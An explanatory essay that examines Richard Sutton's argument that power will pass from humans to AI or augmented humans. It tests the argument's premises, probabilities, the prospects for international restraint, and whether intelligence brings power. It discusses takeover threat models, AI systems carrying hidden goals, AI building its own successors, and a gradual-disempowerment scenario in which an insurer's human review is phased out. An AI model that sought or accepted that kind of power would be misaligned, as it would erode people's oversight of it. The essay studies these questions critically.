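# Richard Sutton's argument that succession to AI is inevitable

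## The four steps and what they are meant to prove

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a kind of AI training in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for this work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found another, Oak Lab, with his collaborator Khurram Javed. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge.

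Sutton also holds that power and resources will pass from present-day humans to AI systems or to "augmented" humans, people whose abilities AI or other technology has greatly raised. He calls this succession, and the term covers both a violent takeover and a slow, peaceful handover. He has a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. He also says that people should welcome it, a separate claim that needs its own reasons.

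Sutton's picture of AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things which actions earn the most reward, without being told which to take. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an NUS News report on a lecture he gave in Singapore, explains this approach. The reward function is the rule that scores the results. For a chess program, it might give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Most of today's chatbots and agents start as large language models, which first learn to predict human text. Sutton thinks that approach will give way to systems that learn from their own experience.

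### The argument in his own words

Sutton's clearest statement of the argument takes about ninety seconds in *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 26 September 2025. Sutton gives four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and "there's no consensus about how the world should be run". Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level and reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fourth, over time "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power". He concludes that these steps together make succession "sort of inevitable".

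Sutton does not defend the steps in his conversation with Patel. He says that they "seem clear and sure to happen", Patel immediately agrees with all four, and they turn to how people should feel about the result. *The Bitter Lesson* offers some support for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. If ability grows with computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper, it would be odd for progress to stop at the human level. His technical work offers less support for the other steps.

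Sutton's conclusion allows for two kinds of successor. He told Patel that succession would be to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". His conclusion would therefore be correct even if no machine ever held power of its own and technologically enhanced people ran everything.

Sutton also sets no date in the argument, saying only "eventually" and "over time", so a succession that took five hundred years would be consistent with it. In the Singapore lecture in June 2025, he did say that superintelligent agents would take several decades. He doesn't promise that succession will turn out well, and he told Patel that the outcome could be good, less good or bad.

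Sutton has defined intelligence in two ways, and the choice affects how closely it is linked to power. Speaking with Patel, he used the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Two weeks earlier, in a talk to a Shanghai conference, he had described it as the ability to learn fast, according to the Chinese news report *外滩大会* (李, 2025). On McCarthy's definition, the link from intelligence to power looks close, because resources and power help with almost any goal. It is still not true by definition, since a brilliant planner with no money and no allies may achieve very little. If intelligence means speed of learning, the link is an empirical claim that has to be checked.

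### How the argument took shape

The idea goes back at least to 2015. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He was asking how to feel about that outcome, which he assumed for the sake of discussion.

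The technical steps appear separately in the abstracts of Sutton's lectures, which the Korean blog fishpoint reproduces in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. In February 2016 he wrote that superintelligences "are not imminent, but they may well occur within our lifetimes". By August 2022 he was presenting a research plan on the premise that a genuine understanding of intelligence was "imminent". He does not discuss who ends up with power in either abstract.

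Succession became a theme of its own in June 2023, when Sutton spoke at a University of Toronto conference. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes the session. Sutton questioned whether alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value, should always be the aim. He called it inevitable that people would augment themselves through technology, and warned against holding AI agents in an inferior status, since they might eventually assert their place as "successors". Rifat reports no four-step argument, but says the discussion covered technological determinism, the view that human choices can hasten or delay the course of technology but not change it. Rifat lists, among the session's takeaways and points of agreement, the idea that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. If Sutton shared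 that view, it is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable".

On 7 July 2023, Sutton gave a keynote, "AI Succession", at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Jacobin quotes him as saying that month that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Turing Post's *FOD#20* includes another remark: "Technologically enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors". Here AIs come after enhanced humans, whereas in the version he gave Patel, augmented humans might be the only successors.

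On 11 September 2025 Sutton spoke by video at another Shanghai event, the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025). This time he gave all four steps, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports he called tenets of "realistic AI prognostication". 金 and 杨 (2025), writing in a Shanghai evening paper, give the fullest wording. They report him as saying that there is no agreement on how the world should run, that no one view overrides the rest, and that superintelligent AI, or humans augmented by superintelligence, will "soon" far surpass today's human intelligence. "Soon" fits badly with the several decades he gave in his Singapore lecture three months before, and it may be a translator's word. The conclusion is also stronger in Chinese. 李 quotes him as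 saying that replacement by AI is inevitable, with no mention of augmented humans.

Sutton spoke on the same theme at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February 2026. The abstract for *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) leaves out the four steps and makes a grander claim, that one may see AI as the "inevitable next big step" in how the universe develops.

### What the four steps leave out

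Written out as premises and a conclusion, the version he gave Patel looks like this:

1. No government, organisation or shared view directs humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence; they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.
5. Therefore, power and resources will pass from present-day humans to AI or to augmented humans.

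The conclusion does not follow from the four premises as stated. All four could be true and present-day humans could still keep their power in at least three ways.

The premise about consensus is in the present tense. It says that the world has no common government or common view, but the argument needs this to remain true until superintelligence exists, and Sutton gives no date for that. Unlimited time makes his other three premises easier to accept, including that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and that the most intelligent agents will prevail. But the longer the research takes, the longer humanity has to go without reaching an agreement, so Sutton can't rely on unlimited time for those premises without accounting for its effect on this one.

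A second gap is that even if nobody speaks for all of humanity, a smaller group might still be able to stop the development of superintelligence. Suppose that a handful of states controlled some input that every developer needed, and agreed to withhold it. Development would stop even though the world remained as divided as ever about how to run itself. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no such group will be both able and willing to block superintelligence for good.

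The last gap is that an AI can gain resources for its owners without gaining power itself. If a firm owns a superintelligent trading system that earns a hundred billion dollars, the money goes into the firm's account. Resources have in one sense flowed to the most intelligent thing around, but in the sense that matters for succession they have gone to the firm's shareholders, who are present-day humans. For succession to occur, the system would have to hold the money itself, or steer its owners so thoroughly that their legal ownership no longer mattered. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary", by which he meant that a system can learn to pursue almost any goal. Serving its owner is one such goal, and if a system were trained to do that and the training kept working, it could grow more capable without ever taking power for itself.

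Sutton could reply that the shareholders now count as augmented humans, since they have a superintelligence at their command. That closes the gap but weakens the conclusion. If anyone with a good enough AI is "augmented", the conclusion means little more than that the powerful people of the future will use powerful AI, which hardly anyone disputes. It also no longer describes a transfer of power, because a billionaire who augments himself hasn't handed power to anyone. For the augmented-human half of the conclusion to tell us something new, either the augmentation must change people so much that they are no longer the present-day humans Sutton starts with, or the power must go to different people.

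### How sure four likely steps can be

Sutton thinks the four premises are sure to hold. Suppose that "sure" means 95%, for each step given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is then the product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3) = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Four steps that each look close to certain can leave nearly one chance in five that at least one fails. If each step is 99% likely, the chance that all four hold is about 96%. Being 95% sure of all four requires being just over 98.7% sure of each.

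That calculation folds the missing premises into the four steps. Counted separately, there are seven premises that must all hold. Multiplying seven chances of 95% gives about 70%, and multiplying seven of 99% gives about 93%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the chances, but they show how close to certain each premise must be for the conclusion to be called "inevitable".

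The product is a lower bound on the probability of succession, because succession could also happen in ways the argument does not mention. The premise about understanding intelligence is the most likely to fail without preventing succession. Developers might build superintelligence without ever working out how intelligence works, and Patel worries in the same interview about power passing quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". Or humanity might reach a consensus after all, but in favor of handing over power. If succession had an even chance of happening in the 30% of cases where at least one of the seven premises fails, its total probability would be about 85%. Refuting one premise therefore weakens Sutton's case for succession without showing that succession will not happen.

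### Will happen, cannot be prevented, should be welcomed

In his talks, Sutton conflates three claims: that succession will happen, that nobody can prevent it, and that people should welcome it. If nobody can prevent succession, it will happen, but no other inference among the three claims is safe.

Patel separates the claim that succession is inevitable from the claim that it is good. He accepts the four steps and the conclusion, but he still wants to steer AI, as far as possible, so that the change is good for humans. Someone could also think that succession would be good but fear that governments will stop it. The four steps contain no premise about what is good, so they do not include AI successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place.

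In the interview, Sutton separates his prediction from the question of attitude. He says he is trying to be realistic about where things stand and then to ask how people should feel about it. He separates the two less clearly in the Los Angeles abstract, where he suggests seeing AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development and says that people who see it this way should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability alone doesn't justify that attitude, since old age is also inevitable and few people take pride in it. If the attitude is instead supposed to follow from AI's place in the history of the universe, the case for it rests on that history and doesn't need the four steps.

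An event can be certain to happen even though people could prevent it. A town may be certain to hold its market next Saturday because no one on the council wants to cancel it, even though the council could. Two of Sutton's four premises are of this kind. They are predictions about what researchers will do, and researchers could in principle do something else. Sutton told his Shanghai audience in 2023 not to resist succession, and his Singapore audience in 2025 to "resist the calls for centralised control". This advice is consistent with believing that resistance is futile, since futile resistance can still do harm, but it is more natural coming from someone who thinks resistance might work. Of the four steps, only the one about consensus gives a reason why humanity could not choose otherwise, so the claim that succession cannot be prevented rests almost entirely on it.

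## Could humanity decide not to build it?

Rivalry is the best reason to think that nobody will stop the development of superintelligence. Suppose two states both fear it, and each scores the outcomes from 0 to 4. If both stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 because it wins a military and economic lead, and the other gets 0. Each state therefore scores higher by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or badly informed. Competing firms are in much the same position.

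In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the broader claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. This is nearly pure technological determinism. They conclude that machines will take over all human work, which falls short of succession. But if they are right about technology in general, no agreement could prevent superintelligence.

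Barnett and colleagues infer that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody will soon make it. Part of their evidence is that two people often make the same invention independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, on different continents and without knowing of each other. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact also developed in similar ways. When the Aztecs and the Spanish first met, both already had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

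These cases show that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminum. But the cases don't show what happens when everyone able to build something agrees not to, because nobody was trying to stop aluminum or the telephone. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever people chose not to invent. The case for determinism therefore rests mostly on what happened when governments tried to hold a technology back.

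### How well past restraint has held

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed attempts to restrain a technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, a policy that collapsed within five years. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread. They conclude that restraint fails when a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. They argue that the apparent successes of restraint fit this pattern, because nuclear power had good substitutes and human cloning would take decades to bring benefits.

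Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but three decades later there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. The United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Various national laws and the disgust of most scientists and voters have held back human cloning without a world authority. But the temptation has been weak, since a government that cloned its best physicists would wait twenty-five years for the results.

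Biological weapons are a harder test, because armies could have used them immediately. The treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972 and now covers nearly every state, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Even so, most states gave these weapons up, and none has used them openly in a major war since. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, cites both this treaty and the restraint on cloning as precedents for banning the most dangerous uses of AI.

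Neither case refutes Barnett and colleagues. States that gave up germ weapons often had nuclear ones, or allies who did, and nobody has yet renounced a technology with as much promise as AI. But Barnett and colleagues' rule is hard to test, because whenever restraint works, they can say that the advantage was too small or too slow, and few technologies clearly meet their standard. Nuclear weapons do. People failed to prevent their invention but have so far had a good deal of influence over what followed. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

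Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, discusses that kind of influence in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay. He rejects total determinism and defends "differential" development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Even if superintelligence is bound to come, it may matter a great deal whether reliable methods of controlling it come first, so delay has a value that the picture of the stream leaves out.

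### Who would have to agree

If a small group of states ever blocks superintelligence, it will probably do so by withholding specialized chips. The most advanced AI systems need huge numbers of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Unlike encryption code, which could spread across the internet in an afternoon, a chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Only a few governments would therefore have to agree.

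Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, has proposed limiting the computing power that anyone may use for AI. Large data centers are easier to find than ideas because they fill whole buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. In *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Brakel (2026) wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that would let outsiders check how chips are being used. He sees this as groundwork for a deal that includes China and the United States.

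Verification changes the scores in the race. Suppose inspectors would catch a state that raced alone, and the others would then cut off its chips, lowering the score for racing alone from 4 to 2. Stopping is then the better choice for each side as long as the other also stops. Racing is still the better choice if the other races, so each government needs some assurance about its rival. But this turns the trap into a problem of trust, which treaties can sometimes solve. The score for racing alone would also fall if leaders came to believe that whoever built superintelligence first would lose control of it, and much of the dispute over inevitability is about whether they will believe that.

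Sutton thinks AI advances mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. If he is right, limiting computing power should slow progress, but the limit might not last. Each year a given amount of computation would cost less and fit into a smaller building, and better algorithms would get more out of it. A limit that inspectors could enforce at a few hundred sites today might have to cover millions of machines in fifty years.

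The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement's own page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's main website has shown 134,015.

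The signatories are asking for a conditional ban, under which development could go ahead if scientists and the public were one day satisfied. Even if the campaign succeeded completely, Sutton's prediction could still come true, because he sets no date for it. But that success would contradict the claim that people have no say in the matter.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which states that AI must remain under human control. They want mandatory testing before companies release advanced models. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of ability. The Dutch prime minister's signature matters because ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines needed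 to produce advanced AI chips. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the next day President Trump told the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre still thought the week's calls for action should dispel the belief that disaster is inevitable. He urged every country to license AI companies and to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

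Trump's position on talks with China turned out to be softer. Four days after the speech, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

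Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

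None of this amounts to a ban on building superintelligence, and most governments want more advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) states a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to stay ahead in the race, and BigGo Finance notes that it tightened those limits just before the Shenzhen summit. The limits give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, but they also show that a government can ration computing power. If China succeeds in making enough good chips at home, Washington will have less to withhold, and any future limit will depend on Beijing's consent.

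Sutton's first premise describes the present well. It is less clear whether it will still do so when superintelligence becomes feasible, because the two governments that matter most began formal talks on the subject only this autumn.

### A small chance every year

Many people find succession inevitable because preventing it would require that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and even a small yearly chance adds up. If there is a constant 2% chance each year that somebody builds it, the chance that nobody does so for 200 years is 0.98^200, or under 2%. The chance that somebody does is therefore about 98%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

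Now suppose that the yearly chance starts at 2% but falls steadily, halving every 20 years as treaties and inspections take hold. Treating the chance as a continuous rate, the total over all future time is

1 − e^(−0.02 × 20 / ln 2) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.58) ≈ 0.44

The total probability never passes about 44%. Unlimited time makes an event certain only if its yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly. If the yearly chance of superintelligence fell to 0.1% and stayed there, its arrival would still be nearly certain, though it might take thousands of years.

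The initial annual chance matters as much as how fast it falls. At the current pace of AI progress, 2% a year looks low. If the chance starts at 20% and still halves every 20 years, the total chance that superintelligence is ever built is above 99%. To bring that total back to 44%, the annual chance would have to halve every two years. Someone who hopes that humanity will never build superintelligence therefore needs restraint to arrive quickly and keep strengthening, even as computation gets cheaper. That is politically demanding, but nothing in Sutton's four steps rules it out.

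Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects to determinism on similar grounds. He grants that humanity coordinates badly at present, but argues that its ability to coordinate can change and that AI might help to improve it. A civilization that could act on shared intentions would be able to choose which technologies to pursue. But institutions of that kind may take a century or more to grow, while AI developers may need only a few years. Kulveit describes a race between people trying to strengthen humanity's ability to coordinate and people whose technology would leave humans with less power. His argument shows that the yearly chance need not stay constant, but not that it will fall soon enough.

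### Why people believe in inevitability

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces confident forecasts of this kind back to the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, while admitting that nobody could yet say how it would happen. Ten years later he added competition to his argument, saying that people had so much to gain that they would stop at nothing to be first.

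Fisher and Severini argue that such forecasts carry a heavy burden of proof. A forecaster has to show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that long-run historical patterns will persist, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. To call the result inevitable, the forecaster must be certain of all three. Fisher and Severini also criticize forecasters on the other side. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth naturally levels off, fitted a curve that had internet use settling at around 72%. It has since passed 90% in the United States.

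This criticism only partly applies to Sutton, because an undated prediction requires only that progress doesn't stop for good, not that it grows exponentially. AI has also advanced a long way since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, which weakens the doubts about feasibility that they report. It is harder for him to answer their remark that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors "have come to believe it is so". In the two-state race, a government that is sure its rival will never stop has no reason to stop either, and prominent scientists make governments a little more confident of this when they announce that nobody can prevent superintelligence.

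In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit argues that the belief that succession is inevitable spreads because it relieves the discomfort of people who build AI. Most of them know the arguments that AI may be dangerous, and most want to think of themselves as good, yet they go on building it. An idea that relieves this discomfort will spread whether or not it is true. This one relieves it by making human obsolescence look like destiny, for which nobody is to blame. Kulveit quotes both the Mechanize essay and Sutton as examples of the ideas that feed successionism.

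One reader objected under the post that it is "bad form to psychologize one's political opponents" before answering their arguments. The reader added that someone could write much the same post about the spread of worries over AI safety, and would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, with a separate rebuttal of successionism. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas of doom and had notes on the subject, but others had already covered it well. He said he needed a case because purely abstract explanations tend to confuse readers, but conceded that he could have used several different ones.

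The objection is fair as far as the truth of determinism goes. Kulveit says he is not examining whether these ideas are true, and a comforting belief can be correct. But his account does give outsiders a reason not to treat AI developers' confidence as independent evidence, since many of them would find inevitability convenient. The same reasoning applies to the confidence of campaigners whose work depends on superintelligence being stoppable.

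### Sutton's warning against central control

Sutton urges people to resist central control of AI because of the danger of authoritarian power. A body that could halt AI research everywhere would have to know what every large computer was doing and be able to punish anyone who disobeyed. A government with those powers could easily use them for other things. Sutton prefers what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which agents with different goals work together without a central authority.

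The worry is serious, and it grows with time. Inspecting a few hundred data centers is no more oppressive than inspecting nuclear plants, but if superintelligence could one day run on a home computer, a permanent ban would require monitoring people's homes. Leaving development alone carries a similar risk, because the first firm or state to build superintelligence might gain more power than any regulator has ever had.

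The danger of authoritarian power is not evidence that people cannot stop AI. If Sutton persuades enough people not to try, he will help make his first premise true. His preference for decentralized cooperation is also compatible with some kinds of halt. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit their largest AI projects and admit each other's inspectors, two powers with different goals would be cooperating without any authority above them.

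## Does greater intelligence bring power?

Sutton expects that if nobody stops the research, researchers will work out how intelligence works and go on to build superintelligence, and the most intelligent agents will end up with the power. Most of the doubt is about the last prediction, because succession could happen without anyone understanding intelligence, and AI has already surpassed the best humans in some fields.

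### Building a mind and understanding it

Sutton thinks AI will change how minds are created. He told Patel that humans, animals and plants are "replicators", which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents produce intelligent children this way. People design AI, however, so he expects them to understand it and be able to change it deliberately. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he predicted that "we will understand AI" and that its core design might fit on about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

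Sutton's own example of parents and children shows that people can create an intelligent being without understanding how its intelligence works. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and AI developers work in a somewhat similar way. To make a large language model, they set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes these little by little until the network predicts text well. Further training rewards it for solving problems and following instructions. Nobody picks the individual weights or can tell from them everything the model will do. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls AI "more grown than made" and says that people do not fully understand it.

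Sutton considers large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, partly because he thinks they have no real goal. They learn to say what a person would say, and predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. Another of his reasons is that they stop learning once people start using them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and Javed, he complains that "the weights never change". He estimates that skill with language makes up about a quarter of intelligence. He also says that no AI system yet learns its own model of the world and then plans with it. Programs that play Go or prove theorems can plan because they have the rules from the start.

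These objections have weakened a little. Patel pointed out that developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on hard problems, and Sutton granted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding tool Cursor does update some of its models' weights with data from users, though he thinks this way of learning is very inefficient. Sutton's alternative is still mostly a plan. He wants an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs, but neural networks that learn new things tend to forget old ones or lose the ability to learn. At MIT he said this is the main reason he has no large-scale examples to show.

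If systems descended from today's language models do become superintelligent, succession could still follow, but people could no longer be sure of understanding their successors. Engineers who understand how a mind works can check its goals before they trust it with anything important. If they have only trained it, they must infer its goals from its behavior in tests and hope it behaves the same way elsewhere.

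Sutton's own design might not provide much more assurance. His agent would start with no knowledge of the world and invent its own concepts and problems. The five pages would describe how it learns, but what it had learned after ten years would be spread over perhaps a trillion weights. The core of a language model's design also fits on a few pages, but the trained models are still hard to understand.

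Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any single mind, partly because it contains other minds. Javed says that two equally large AI systems could never fully model each other. By that reasoning, a person has little hope of fully modeling a superintelligence. Sutton warned Patel that an AI that copied knowledge from another AI might also take in "hidden goals". If a superintelligence would struggle to spot such goals, its human designers probably would too.

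### How far AI has passed human level

The broadest evidence that AI will not stop at human level comes from the kind of system that Sutton calls a dead end. Clark recounts that AI passed the bar exam in 2023, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and reached gold a year later. AI systems also helped write new mathematical proofs in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos later found previously unknown flaws in software.

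AI is also doing more of the research that produces better AI. Clark says Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. In one experiment there, a single person ran a team of nine AI agents, setting some of the initial directions for their research on alignment. Clark expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors without human help by December 2028.

Sutton would say that mathematics is a special case. A program that looks for proofs can compute exactly what each permitted step does, whereas a robot has to push a door to find out what happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) makes the related point that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can easily check.

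Narayanan's team has also found a weakness in reliability. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can safely give it those tasks, but if every task has a 30% chance of failure, the company can hardly trust it with anything. Both agents would get the same score on ordinary benchmarks. Narayanan's team measured consistency separately, along with whether agents cope with small changes, notice their own mistakes and avoid disastrous ones. Across models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

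This matters for power because anyone who runs an organization has to make a long series of decisions. If an agent gets each decision right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a hundred in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. People make mistakes too, and nothing in Narayanan's results suggests that the gap is permanent.

AlphaGo played Go better than any human, and its successor AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo, so human level need not be a ceiling. But superintelligence would require surpassing humans at nearly all intellectual work, and current results fall short of that. On some tasks there may also be little room to improve. No mind could predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow too fast. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them. If he is right, a superintelligence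 would have less of an advantage over humans than the word "superintelligence" implies.

### Why ability might attract power

Sutton uses McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which ties it to achieving goals, so whether a system counts as intelligent depends on what counts as a goal. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton proposed in a 2016 post, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to treat it as having one. An AI could meet this test without feelings or ambition.

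Resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may seek them, but people may also hand them over. Investors give their savings to the fund manager who earns the best returns, whether or not she wants to be powerful. An AI could gain a great deal of influence this way without seeking it.

Human history supports Sutton only up to a point. He remarked to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The few who control them are not the cleverest people alive, and they owe their positions to things such as birth, loyalty, luck and a willingness to fight. Sutton could answer that humans differ little from one another in intelligence, and that a better comparison is between humans and chimpanzees. But the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power over nature has grown enormously through shared knowledge, tools and institutions. AI systems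 might take over all of these, but they would need more than raw intelligence to do so.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, raised a different objection at the 2023 Toronto session. He said that people who worry about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that "there's virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". He thought such fears came from equating intelligence with dominance. According to Rifat, Sutton agreed and said he was trying to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

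The historical record looks worse if it includes the animal species that humans have wiped out, usually unintentionally, by hunting them or taking their land. In any case, succession doesn't require extermination. Chimpanzees are still alive, but they have no say in what happens to their forests. Sutton can therefore accept Agüera y Arcas's point and keep his prediction. It is harder to reconcile his view that people can design relations with AI that avoid dominance with his view that the most intelligent agents are bound to end up with the power. If people can shape those relations, they may also be able to shape how power is divided.

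### Capability and permission

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into "capability and power" and predict that control will stay mainly with people and organizations. Capability is what a system can do, while its power also depends on what people connect it to and let it decide. A program that could run a bank brilliantly has no power over the bank until somebody gives it access to the accounts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society.

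In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan compares AI to electricity. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric ones and gained little. It took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around electricity, with new training and labor laws. He expects adapting to AI to take decades too. In the meantime, he thinks knowledge workers will become more like crane operators, who stay in control of a machine that does the heavy lifting.

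Narayanan sharply criticizes people who accept a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires humans, and who hope only that the AI will be well aligned. He calls that future "already dystopian", whatever the AI's goals, because it would harm human dignity and democracy, and he wants policy to prevent it. He also hopes that people equipped with AI will outperform AI acting alone, though these people might themselves count as the successors under Sutton's broad wording.

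If Narayanan is right, a superintelligence could exist for a long time without holding power, though he says this outcome is "not guaranteed". His argument shows that AI needs permission to gain power, but not whether people will keep refusing permission when they would lose a lot by refusing.

### How an insurer could lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could give that permission away without meaning to. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over human labor and thinking, institutions need people less, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence. Competition drives most of this change, so no AI has to rebel.

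Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year. An AI decides each claim, and an employee reviews the decision at a cost of $20. The AI gets 2% of claims wrong, and each uncaught mistake costs $1,500 in lawsuits and lost business. Without review, mistakes would cost an average of 0.02 × $1,500 = $30 per claim, so reviewers who catch every mistake save the insurer a net $10 per claim.

Suppose a better model gets only 0.5% of claims wrong. Unreviewed mistakes then cost an average of $7.50 per claim, so an insurer that stops reviewing claims saves $12.50 on each, or $12.5 million a year. If one company does this and cuts its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose customers, even if their managers believe that a person should look at every claim. AI's poor reliability protects human jobs and human control today, but it is also the problem that AI developers are working hardest to fix.

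The reviewers leave, and after a few years hardly anyone at the company knows how to judge a claim. The AI starts to set prices, and later to recommend which markets to enter. The directors still vote on every recommendation, but all the analysis they see comes from the AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that people in this position have real control only if they have enough time, information and incentive to contest the system's proposals. The directors have little of any of these. They could dismiss the AI's supplier, but they would have to hire another.

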